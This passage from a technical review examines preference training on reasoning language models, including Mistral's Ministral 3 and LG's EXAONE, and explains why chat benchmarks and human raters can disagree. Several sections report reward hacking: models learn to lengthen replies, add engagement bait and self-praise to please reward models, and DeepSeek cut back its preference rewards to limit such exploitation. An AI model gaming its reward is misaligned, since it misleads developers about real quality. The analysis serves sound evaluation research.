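| 3B | no significant gain | better | after online DPO |

Neither the discussion nor the chart's caption names the benchmarks or gives the size of the gains. Elsewhere, *Ministral 3* evaluates chat with Arena-Hard, WildBench and MM-MT-Bench, an image-based test that Mistral itself published.

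The misreading comes from a change of wording between two sentences. The first states that online DPO improved the 14B and 8B models on "alignment benchmarks", and the second that the 3B model did not improve significantly on "public benchmarks". A hurried reader may think these are two kinds of test and conclude that online DPO helps with alignment but not on public benchmarks.

However, the chart's caption calls the tests on which the larger models improved "chat benchmarks". Arena-Hard and WildBench are public chat benchmarks, which researchers in this field also call alignment benchmarks. The two sentences differ in the size of the model they describe. The 3B results do differ between public benchmarks and Mistral's own human evaluation, and Mistral trusted the human evaluation enough to release the 3B version that had been through online DPO.

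Mistral reports no statistical test, so it probably uses "significant" in the everyday sense of "large". The 3B model's scores may have risen slightly or stayed level, and a small fall is also possible from the wording alone.

The paper's table of chat results covers the Instruct models, which never went through reasoning training, so its scores should not be quoted for the reasoning models. In that table, the 14B model scores 55.1 on Arena-Hard, the 8B 50.9 and the 3B 30.5. Mistral's *Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning-2512*, the model card for the largest reasoning model, also lists Arena-Hard and WildBench under Instruct, and gives mathematics, science and coding scores for the reasoning models.

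### Why did the 3B model's benchmark scores not improve?

Mistral's only hint is its remark in the footnote that the 3B base model was more sensitive to fine-tuning hyperparameters than the larger two. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer picks before training, such as the size of each update or, in DPO, the value of β. If Mistral used settings that suited the larger models, those settings may have changed the 3B model too little, or so much that new faults offset the improvements. Repeating the stage on the 3B model with several settings would test this. Mistral does not report whether it tried this or whether all three sizes used the same settings.

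For the 3B model, Mistral also replaced the unstable ordinary SFT with distillation from Magistral Small 1.2, which stabilised the reinforcement learning that followed. Some of the original instability may have remained and limited how much online DPO could improve the model.

The new teacher could also have had the opposite effect, by making the 3B model better at conversation before online DPO began. In a separate SFT experiment, Mistral compared two internal versions of Mistral Medium 3 as teachers, one with preference training and one without. Students of the version with preference training were always substantially better. If Magistral Small 1.2 had preference training too, the 3B model may have learned some conversational skill from it, leaving less for online DPO to add, but Mistral does not say whether it did. In the Medium 3 experiment, students of the preference-trained teacher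 kept their advantage after their own preference training, which suggests that a good teacher does not make the later stage redundant.

Limited capacity is perhaps the most intuitive explanation, since a 3B model has less room for both long reasoning and good conversation. Small models can still gain a lot on chat benchmarks. Yin and colleagues' 3B Llama chat model gained about 20 points on Arena-Hard from training with a reward model. But that model did not also have to preserve long reasoning, so capacity could still be the limit for a small model that has to do both. Olmo 3's results fit this explanation loosely, because DPO raised the AlpacaEval score of the 32B reasoning model by more than that of the 7B. However, they suggest that a 3B model would gain less, not that it would gain nothing.

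The last possibility is that the 3B model improved, but too little for the benchmarks to detect. A gain of a point or two is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. Chance could also have produced the favourable human evaluation.

Mistral tested none of these explanations, and several could be true together. For example, unsuitable settings might have produced a small gain that the benchmarks missed. A small real gain seems the most likely explanation because it fits both the flat benchmarks and the better human ratings, while capacity alone seems the least likely.

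The results also don't establish that the method needs a minimum model size between 3B and 8B. The 3B model differs from the others in its SFT and in how many rounds of pruning produced it, as well as in size. To separate the effect of SFT from the other two, Mistral could have given the 8B model the same kind of SFT as the 3B and then applied online DPO.

### What Mistral did not measure

The most important missing figures are the mathematics and coding scores from immediately before online DPO. Preference training can damage such skills, as it did when Wu and colleagues taught a chat model to think before answering. Mistral gives scores for the finished reasoning models only, next to Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size:

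| Test | Ministral 14B | Qwen3 14B | Ministral 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Ministral 3B | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 77.5 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 73.7 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 69.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 67.5 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.2 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 53.4 | 60.1 |
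| PhyBench (physics) | 26.0 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 64.6 | 59.3 | 61.6 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 51.3 |

The 14B model beats its Qwen counterpart on all six tests, and the 3B beats a slightly larger Qwen model on five. Online DPO therefore did not ruin their reasoning. But we can't tell from these comparisons whether it raised or lowered their scores, since a model that scores 85.0 on AIME 2025 after the stage could have scored 84 or 89 before it.

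The way Mistral scored these tests adds some uncertainty. It reports "pass@16" for all of them except LiveCodeBench, which gets pass@5. Pass@16 normally counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, but Mistral says it uses the metric to reduce variance, which sounds more like averaging over 16 attempts. Under the usual definition, a model could get much worse at solving problems in a single attempt while its score barely changed. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt fell from 50% to 30%, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts would still be 99.7%.

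Mistral also gives no error bars for the chat results and few clues to how reliable the human evaluation was. It doesn't report the number of raters or prompts, the margin of preference, or whether raters knew which version they were reading. The number of comparisons matters because a 55% win rate could easily be luck over 100 comparisons, but almost certainly not over 2,000. Without these details, the evaluation is only modest evidence that the 3B model improved. Mistral had a practical reason to get the answer right, since it was choosing which version to release, but it was also judging its own work.

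Mistral also reports no run without the rubric step, so it is unclear how much of the final result depends on using both that step and online DPO. Online DPO might have achieved just as much straight after the training on technical problems. The models may also have had too little chat training, in which case a longer rubric step might have produced similar gains. Testing that would require giving a second copy of each model the same amount of extra training, but with rubrics instead of online DPO.

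Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps, because Mistral did not release the checkpoints from just before online DPO and only the finished models can be tested. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) tested them on TravelBench, a set of travel-planning tasks that require tools and sometimes several turns of conversation. The 14B reasoning model scored 47.35 overall, and the 14B Instruct model scored 40.47. The finished reasoning model can evidently handle a practical conversation, at least compared with the Instruct model. But TravelBench mainly tests whether a model handles the task correctly, so the scores are weak evidence of how pleasant or clear the replies are, and the lead could come from any of the four training steps.

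### Mistral's later models

Mistral has not repeated the experiment on a newer Ministral family. On 4 December 2026, its documentation page *Ministral 3 (3B)* listed no later generation and still offered the 3B reasoning weights, a year after their release.

Mistral has moved away from separate chat and reasoning versions of its larger models. Mistral (2026) describes Mistral Small 4, released in March, as a hybrid that combines chat, reasoning and coding. According to the model card, it replaces the separate Magistral reasoning line and lets users switch between modes. The same weights in a hybrid have to produce both quick replies and long proofs, so a developer can no longer leave conversation to a separate chat model. The effect of each training stage on chat therefore matters more, but the hybrid design isn't evidence of which stages Mistral used or in what order.

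The same uncertainty applies to Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that Mistral previewed on 6 October 2026. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning brought large gains in coding and cybersecurity before Mistral released the weights later that month. The model's lightest reasoning setting, "low", replaced an option to turn reasoning off.

Mistral published more detailed human comparisons for this model than for Ministral 3. In blind comparisons, graders at an outside company, Surge, preferred the model's answers to those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on 64% of prompts, and to those of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22%. However, the graders were judging code, and they compared the model with its competitors rather than with an earlier checkpoint.

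If the preview version had already been through a preference stage, Mistral either repeated that stage after the extra reinforcement learning or released a model whose last training stage was reinforcement learning. The choice could matter for conversation, since Olmo 3's 32B model lost its chat gains from DPO during a long run of reinforcement learning. Mistral promised at the preview's launch to share more about its post-training method as it worked towards releasing the weights.

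## Why can public benchmarks and human raters disagree about the same model?

After online DPO, Mistral's 3B reasoning model did better with the company's own raters but showed no significant gain on public benchmarks. Both results can be right, because a benchmark can be too small to detect a real improvement, its judge model can score answers differently from people, and its prompts may not test what the model has learned. Differences in scoring or prompts can also raise a model's benchmark score without human raters noticing any improvement.

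### Gains too small to see

A win rate is an average over a limited set of prompts, and another set of equally good prompts would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If each reply either wins or loses, a win rate $s$ on $n$ prompts has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. For a 30% win rate on 500 prompts, that is about 4 points each way. A comparison of two scores is less certain still, because both contain error. If a model rises from 30% to 33% after a preference stage and we treat the two scores as unrelated, the gain is 3 points plus or minus 5.8.

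But the scores are related, since both versions answered the same prompts. Miller recommends subtracting one version's score from the other's prompt by prompt, which removes the difficulty that the versions share:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' scores across prompts. The more often the versions win and lose on the same prompts, the smaller the error. In the example, the model has won 15 more prompts out of 500, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many results changed along the way:

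| Prompts newly won | Prompts newly lost | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50 | 3.0 ± 4.2 |
| 35 | 20 | 3.0 ± 2.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.0 ± 1.9 |

The top row is probably the most realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error of the difference between two scores is usually about the same as the error of a single score, which would be 4 points here. Much of the remaining error came from randomness in the answers a model sampled, so averaging several answers per question reduces it. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, pairing cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging cut it to between 2 and 4. Coding answers are either right or wrong, whereas a judge model adds its own noise to the scores.

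Human raters often compare the old and new replies directly. If 500 independent comparisons split 60 to 40, that is clear evidence of a real preference, because two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven only about once in 100,000 tries. It is also a much larger effect than a three-point gain on a benchmark. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a version that rises from 30% to 33% against a fixed baseline should beat its predecessor in only 53.5% of direct comparisons. A version that beats its predecessor 60% of the time should rise from 30% to about 39%. Sampling error can therefore easily explain a flat benchmark score when raters prefer the new version by a narrow margin, but not when they prefer it by a wide one. Mistral did not publish its raters' margin, so it could have been narrow or wide for the 3B model.

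Comparing every model with one fixed baseline also wastes prompts. If the baseline beats both versions of a model on a prompt, that prompt does not help to separate them. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models in turn as the baseline for Arena-Hard 2.0. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With an average baseline, 54% of prompts separated any two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of the separating prompts, a researcher would need about 1,140 prompts, or 930 with a test that also counts how clear each win was. Both are more than Arena-Hard has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing models directly when there are no more than three, which includes testing one model before and after preference optimisation.

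The true uncertainty may be larger than these formulas give. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. On that estimate, a reported margin of error of 4 points should be about 7 to 10. Scores also vary between training runs. When Yin and colleagues trained a model twice with the same recipe but different random seeds, the copies scored 52.5 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval, so a 1.5-point gain after a preference stage could come from the choice of seed.

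### Length, formatting and the choice of judge

People reward style as well as judge models do. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated the effect by adding style to the model that turns votes into ratings:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z\big)$$

The $\beta$ terms are the models' strengths. The list $z$ holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference sways voters. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held equal, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

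Length control on AlpacaEval uses the same idea but corrects only for length. Both corrections can remove too much, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and often better, and the regression may count that benefit as an effect of length. The corrections can also remove too little, because they adjust only for features someone chose to count. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of LMArena's correction that adds emoji and emotional tone.

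The models from Yin and colleagues are a good test of these corrections, since training on chat prompts did lengthen replies. On AlpacaEval, the chat-trained model's median reply was 729 tokens, against about 440 for the model trained by RLVR on mathematics. The table shows how far the chat-trained model's lead depends on the scoring:

| Scoring | Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | Lead |
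|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, no correction | 30.8 | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, second judge | 8.9 | 21.9 | 13.0 |
| Arena-Hard, no correction | 64.2 | 79.4 | 15.2 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 62.8 | 77.0 | 14.2 |
| Arena-Hard, second judge | 32.8 | 40.5 | 7.7 |

Length accounts for almost 7 points of the chat-trained model's lead on AlpacaEval, while style accounts for only one point of its lead on Arena-Hard. Changing the judge from Qwen2-72B-Instruct to Gemini 3.8 Flash has a much larger effect, cutting the lead by half or more on both tests. With Gemini as the judge, the chat-trained model still leads by far more than the margin of error of about 2 points.

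The AlpacaEval lead shrinks under Gemini partly because both models win far less often against GPT-4 Turbo when Gemini is the judge, and scores near zero have less room to differ. The chat-trained model's odds of winning are 3.7 times the other model's under Qwen2 and 2.9 times under Gemini, which is a more modest decline. The results therefore still support the conclusion that chat training helps conversation. A gain of only three points is much less reliable, since it would shrink to about one point if it fell in the same proportion as the AlpacaEval lead.

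Scores from different judges may not be comparable, even within one project. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, warns against comparing its preliminary chat scores, which came from Llama and Qwen judges, with its main results, which came from GPT judges. A judge can also favour related models. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), a version of GPT-4o judged 23 models and ranked its own earlier version first.

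Judge models are also inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge on AlpacaEval may prefer model A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A, so model rankings depend on the choice of baseline. In a before-and-after test, a model could therefore beat its earlier version in direct comparison but do no better, or even worse, against a baseline such as GPT-4 Turbo.

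### A reward model and a judge with the same tastes

Preference optimisation trains a model to write replies that a reward model scores highly, and a chat benchmark then measures how highly a judge model scores its replies. If the reward model and the judge both give higher scores to long answers with many headings, the benchmark score can rise without the replies becoming more useful.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, found signs of this with a small reward model. They started from AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which had already been trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and trained copies of it against reward models ranging from 7B to 72B. Training with the 72B reward model gave the best Arena-Hard score under style control. With the 7B reward model, the score changed substantially depending on whether style control was on, and training raised the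 reward largely by making replies longer. Reply length was much more stable with the 72B reward model. The smaller reward models also harmed mathematics more, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3 points lower after training with the 7B than with the 72B. Wang and colleagues describe the large style gap only for the 7B reward model, so their results do not establish a steady trend with size.

Size alone may matter less than whether the reward model can separate content from length. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested how often reward models score a concise good answer above a wordy bad one. Models trained with the more accurate reward models had higher length-controlled scores relative to their uncorrected scores.

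Yin and colleagues also compared reward models of three sizes, all trained on the same preference data. Chat models trained with the 3B and 4B reward models scored 80.3 and 81.3 on Arena-Hard without style control, slightly above the 79.4 for the chat model trained with the 8B version. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, they scored 54.0 and 53.5, well below the 8B version's 61.2. A developer using only Arena-Hard would have concluded that the smallest reward model was as good as the largest. The results may differ partly because only the AlpacaEval scores were adjusted for length, but the two tests also use different prompts.

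Training with a poorly chosen reward model can raise a model's score on one chat benchmark and lower it on another. Bhaskar and colleagues used ArmoRM, a weaker reward model than their usual one, to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons before replying. The trained model's AlpacaEval score rose from 29.7 to 43.3, while its WildBench score fell from −1.6 to −5.9 and its creative-writing score from 75.1 to 63.3. ArmoRM's preferences evidently matched AlpacaEval's better than those of the other two benchmarks.

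Reasoning may change which quirks a model exploits. Bhaskar and colleagues measured four habits in replies to AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts, before and after training the same Llama base model against their usual reward model. One was "engagement bait", which means ending with an offer to continue, such as asking whether the user would like to hear more. Another was self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response".

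| Change after reinforcement learning | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per reply | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Replies ending in engagement bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Replies containing self-praise | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

All four habits increased in both models, but the model without reasoning relied more on lists and the reasoning model more on engagement bait and self-praise. Style control adjusts for lists but not for the other two, so it probably corrects less of what the reasoning model learned to exploit. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and some engagement bait, such as an offer to continue, is sometimes useful. The reasoning model also learned a planted quirk faster. After 70 steps of the training that rewarded the word "absolutely", 96% of its replies contained it, compared with 19%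 for the model without reasoning.

### Hard prompts and everyday requests

A benchmark also can't measure improvement on requests it doesn't include. Apart from its creative-writing prompts, Arena-Hard 2.0 consists of difficult requests, such as software engineering problems, mathematics questions and logic puzzles. AlpacaEval takes its instructions from the test sets of five earlier projects, published in 2022 and 2023. Both benchmarks grade a single reply, so they can't show whether a model's fifth reply still takes into account that the user is vegetarian, or whether the model stops asking questions and starts helping at the right point.

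A benchmark's judge and human raters can agree about every reply and still reach different verdicts on a model, because they see different mixes of prompts. Suppose a preference stage raises a model's win rate on everyday requests from 30% to 40% but leaves its technical answers unchanged. If 80% of the benchmark's prompts are technical, the overall win rate rises by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. If 80% of the human raters' prompts are everyday requests, it rises by 8 points.

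Benchmark scores can rise more than human ratings when the training prompts resemble the benchmark. For example, a preference optimisation stage that concentrates on difficult technical requests can raise Arena-Hard scores while barely improving the model's help with a condolence letter.

### How well do chat benchmarks predict human preference?

The most favourable evidence for chat benchmarks comes from comparing their rankings with those on Chatbot Arena. In early 2024, Dubois and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, where 1 means an identical order. Without the length correction, the correlation was 0.94. The 0.98 figure covers 38 models of widely varying ability.

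Don-Yehiya and colleagues found much weaker agreement among 22 more recent models on Arena-Hard 2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.48. They used a different measure, Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The benchmark and the voters therefore agreed on about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the baseline. But single-baseline rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with the ranking the same judge produced by comparing every pair of models, so most of the disagreement with voters comes from the judge's preferences or the prompts rather than the baseline.

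A high correlation between a benchmark and human ratings across models can also reflect general ability more than conversational skill. Strong models tend to be good at everything, so many tests rank strong and weak models in roughly the right order. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* introduces AlignEval, which scores a model by how well it evaluates other models' answers, without using a judge to grade the model's own replies. Combined with IFEval, a test of simple checkable instructions, it predicted Arena rankings as well as or better than benchmarks that use judge models. But a test that ranks different models well may still fail to detect the effect of a preference stage, which changes one model's manner while leaving most of its abilities unchanged.

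Agreement can be far worse on individual replies. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) compared two judge models with human raters on replies from healthcare chatbots. The judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the humans' ratings. For replies in Kannada, a language of southern India, humans strongly preferred Alibaba's Qwen3, while GPT-4o favoured the Indian model Sarvam-M. Ratings of single replies are noisy, which lowers both correlations, and the result may not carry over to general chat in English. Still, it shows that agreement between two judge models is weak evidence that people would agree with them, which limits what a second judge can add to the results from Yin and colleagues.

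A developer may care about more than human preference. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A model can therefore please a judge more without improving on those measures.

### The limits of in-house raters

Human raters are the right judges of whether people like a reply, but presentation can mislead them too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A company's in-house panel could likewise prefer a model that has only become more fluent or thorough-looking, and companies rarely report applying anything like style control to their panels' ratings.

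Small panels also make results look more certain than they are. If five people make 100 judgments each, the 500 judgments are not independent, because a rater who likes brief answers will bring that preference to all 100 of theirs. Miller describes the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage. On one such test, allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. If grouping by rater multiplied the error by 2.5, the interval around a 60–40 split in 500 comparisons would run from about 49% to 71%, and the result would no longer clearly favour either model. Readers therefore need to know the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons.

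The human evaluation published by Bhaskar and colleagues is too small to show whether human raters agree with the judge. They ranked replies from three models to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model wrote which. Their 8B model that reasons before replying beat its counterpart without reasoning on 62% of prompts, in line with the judge's scores, but with so few prompts the confidence interval runs from about 49% to 75%. On the full benchmark, the judge gave the 8B model without reasoning 33.2 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 16.3, yet the human evaluators preferred the 70B model on 60% of prompts. They noticed that the 70B model's replies were very short, which hurt it overall but helped on some questions, such as mathematics problems. The judge may have overrated the longer answers, or the reversal may be chance, since two equally good models could easily produce a 30 out of 50 split.

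## What have other preference stages on reasoning models gained and lost?

Several developers besides Mistral have given reasoning-trained models a round of preference training. The starting checkpoint matters when comparing their results. If a model has been through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, preference training has to improve its replies without undoing what it learned by trial and error. A model that has only had SFT on another model's reasoning traces may have more room to improve in the reasoning itself. Developers have published far more before-and-after scores for models trained only on traces than for models that started from a reinforcement-learning checkpoint.

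### EXAONE 4.0

LG released EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025 in two sizes, 32B and 1.2B, each with a reasoning mode and a non-reasoning mode. LG trained both modes together during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with 1.5 tokens of reasoning data for every token of non-reasoning data. When the share of reasoning data was too large, the model tended to behave as if reasoning mode were on even when it was off. LG then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and checkable instructions.

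*EXAONE 4.0* (2025) reports that the model got worse at other types of task after reinforcement learning. LG attributes this to the model's specialisation in reasoning, and notes that the rewards did not account for human preference. The training included a KL penalty to preserve what the model learned in SFT, but this was evidently not enough. LG compared the model with its own earlier checkpoint, so the result is useful evidence that reinforcement learning can cause a loss. But LG doesn't name the tasks or say how far the scores fell.

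LG's remedy was two stages of preference training on the model's own answers. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote 4 to 16 answers to each query, and LG picked a preferred and a rejected one using a "hybrid reward", which draws on correctness, human preference, language consistency and conciseness, depending on the task.

1. **Shortening the reasoning.** For reasoning problems with checkable answers, the preferred answer is the shortest correct one. The aim is to save tokens without losing accuracy.
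2. **Matching human preference.** LG ranks answers by a preference reward and by whether they stay in the right language. In reasoning mode, it judges only the final answer and ignores the trace. It also mixes in some data from the shortening stage to keep training stable.

Reusing that data probably also helps to protect the model's mathematics.

Both stages use SimPER, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

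$$\mathcal{L}=-\bar p(y_w)+\bar p(y_l),\qquad \bar p(y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The quantity $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its $\bar p$ is 0.6. A 2,000-token answer with the same typical probability also gets 0.6, so an answer doesn't carry more weight just because it is long. In DPO, by contrast, the log-ratio adds up changes over every token.

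SimPER's loss also has a lower bound of −1, because $\bar p$ always lies between 0 and 1, and the gradient from a rejected answer shrinks as that answer becomes unlikely. But the loss has no term that keeps the model close to the checkpoint that learned to reason, so LG has to rely on other safeguards, such as training on the model's own answers and reusing the reasoning data.

LG does not specify whether the loss covers the trace as well as the reply. If it does, averaging over tokens could give the reply too little weight. With a 5,000-token trace and a 300-token reply, the reply would make up less than 6% of the tokens averaged, although it is the only part that LG judged for human preference.

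LG gives scores only for the finished models, and none of them comes from an open-ended chat benchmark such as WildBench. The nearest substitutes are IFEval and Multi-IF, which tests instructions over several turns:

| Model | Mode | IFEval | Multi-IF (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | reasoning | 83.7 | 73.5 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | non-reasoning | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | reasoning | 67.8 | 53.9 |
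| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | non-reasoning | 74.7 | 62.1 |

The 32B model follows instructions about equally well with and without reasoning. The 1.2B model scores 7 to 8 points lower when it reasons, even after both preference stages. LG used different sampling settings for the two modes, which may account for part of the difference.

After the shortening stage, the larger 32B model still depended on very long traces. When LG cut the reasoning limit from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 85.3 to 74.8. LG does not report trace lengths from before the stage, so it is unknown how much the stage shortened them.

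### K-EXAONE and EXAONE 4.5

LG kept the same order for K-EXAONE, a much larger model with 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. In *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology*, LG AI Research says that being smart is not enough and that the model needs a final stage to make it safer and more natural to talk to. This stage concentrates on chat, safety, instruction following, tool use and creative writing.

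K-EXAONE's preference stage replaces SimPER with GrouPER, which learns from a whole group of answers instead of a pair. Fixed rules check matters such as safety and whether the answer followed the instructions, and a rubric scores qualities such as creativity, logic and naturalness. In a slightly simplified form, the loss for $G$ answers with rewards $r_i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\bar p(y_i),\qquad A_i=2\,\frac{r_i-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}-1$$

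LG's version standardises the rewards and then rescales them to a range from −1 to +1, so the standardising has no effect on the final weights. Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Their weights are +1, +0.43, +0.14 and −1, so training strongly favours the best answer, mildly favours the middle two and discourages the worst. With only two answers, the formula gives half the SimPER loss.

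GrouPER gets more information from each prompt than training on a single pair would, but it also exaggerates small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 produce weights of +1, 0, 0 and −1, as though the best and worst answers were far apart. Mistral's soft labels instead reduce the influence of small differences.

K-EXAONE scores much higher than EXAONE 4.0 in some areas that the preference stage targets. In reasoning mode, it scores 67.3 on IFBench, against 36.0 for the older 32B model, and responds safely to 96.1% of the prompts in LG's own safety benchmark, against 58.0%. However, K-EXAONE is more than seven times as large and had different training throughout. The preference stage is a more plausible cause of the safety gain than of the IFBench gain, because K-EXAONE's reinforcement learning covered instruction following but not safety. SFT could have contributed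 to both.

By April 2026, LG was using preference training before reinforcement learning as well as to repair models after it. *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a 33B model that accepts images, describes several preference stages, some before RLVR and others at the end. The stages target skills ranging from reading charts to dialogue and safety. For visual tasks, LG uses ordinary DPO with β at 0.1, because the reference model keeps training stable. For text, it uses GrouPER with groups of four, to make better use of prompts that have several rejected answers.

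LG did not publish a version of EXAONE 4.5 without these stages, so their effect is unknown. It is also unclear whether LG continued the practice in the next model, K-EXAONE's successor. LG AI Research's model card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, mentions post-training only in general terms. It lists a rise on IFEval from 89.7 to 92.4, but the successor is also more than three times as large as K-EXAONE.

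### DeepSeek and NVIDIA

To build R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek first trained a model by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and used it to generate traces. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on those traces and on general examples, and ran reinforcement learning again. This last stage is often described as a preference stage after reinforcement learning, but it started from the SFT checkpoint rather than from the model that generated the traces.

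R1's last training stage used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference rewards, from reward models, for general requests. According to DeepSeek's later account of the training, chat scores rose substantially, by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 on Arena-Hard. Mathematics scores rose slightly, so there was no visible loss in reasoning. But DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last few hundred steps, because it found that longer use encouraged the model to exploit them. The scores cover the whole stage, so they don't show how much the preference rewards added.

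The training stages also vary within NVIDIA's 2025 Llama-Nemotron family. All the models had SFT on reasoning traces, but only the largest, Ultra, then had large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning before preference training. The middle-sized model, Super, skipped that step, so its results belong with those of models that had only imitated traces. For Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, NVIDIA ran SFT, then RLVR across many kinds of task, then RLHF. K-EXAONE's training followed the same broad order, but its preference stage used a DPO-style loss instead of reinforcement learning.

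### DeepDistill-32B: correct answers as preferences

DeepDistill-32B belongs with the models that had only imitated traces. Tian and colleagues trained one copy with ordinary DPO and another with LD-DPO, the length-desensitised version:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 75.8 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 71.6 |
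| After DPO | 78.5 | 65.7 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 86.4 | 70.9 |
| After LD-DPO | 77.5 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 89.0 | 74.9 |

Ordinary DPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 7.5 points but lowered the IFEval score, a loss that would be missed by looking only at the chat benchmark. LD-DPO raised Arena-Hard by 10.1 points without lowering IFEval.

Tian and colleagues built the pairs without human preferences. For each query, they paired the best and worst of R1's answers, and the rejected one had to fail a correctness check. They began with about 67,600 queries, 73% of them mathematics or code and only 6% instruction following. The Arena-Hard gain therefore came from teaching the model to prefer correct answers. Arena-Hard leans towards coding, which makes the gain less surprising and only weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

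Tian and colleagues attribute the fall on IFEval to verbosity, but their figures only partly support this. The model's average output on IFEval was 1,073 tokens before training, 1,363 after DPO and 1,307 after LD-DPO. The two trained models' scores differ by almost 15 points, although their average outputs differ by only 56 tokens. Perhaps the DPO model put more of its extra tokens into the reply, where they could break a length limit, while the LD-DPO model put more into the trace. DPO may also have damaged instruction following in a way unrelated to length. A breakdown of which instructions each model failed would help separate these explanations.

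Longer output could also have helped on Arena-Hard, where average output length grew by 37% with DPO and 28% with LD-DPO. But LD-DPO scored higher than DPO with shorter output, so length can't explain its lead.

### CantoneseLLM v2: repaired reasoning, ignored instructions

Preference training can also repair a reasoning trace that SFT has broken. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted Alibaba's 8B and 30B Qwen3 models to reason and reply in Cantonese. They trained the base models on Cantonese and Hong Kong text, then restored chat and reasoning skills by subtracting the weights of Qwen's base model from those of its finished model and adding the difference to their own weights. They then applied SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

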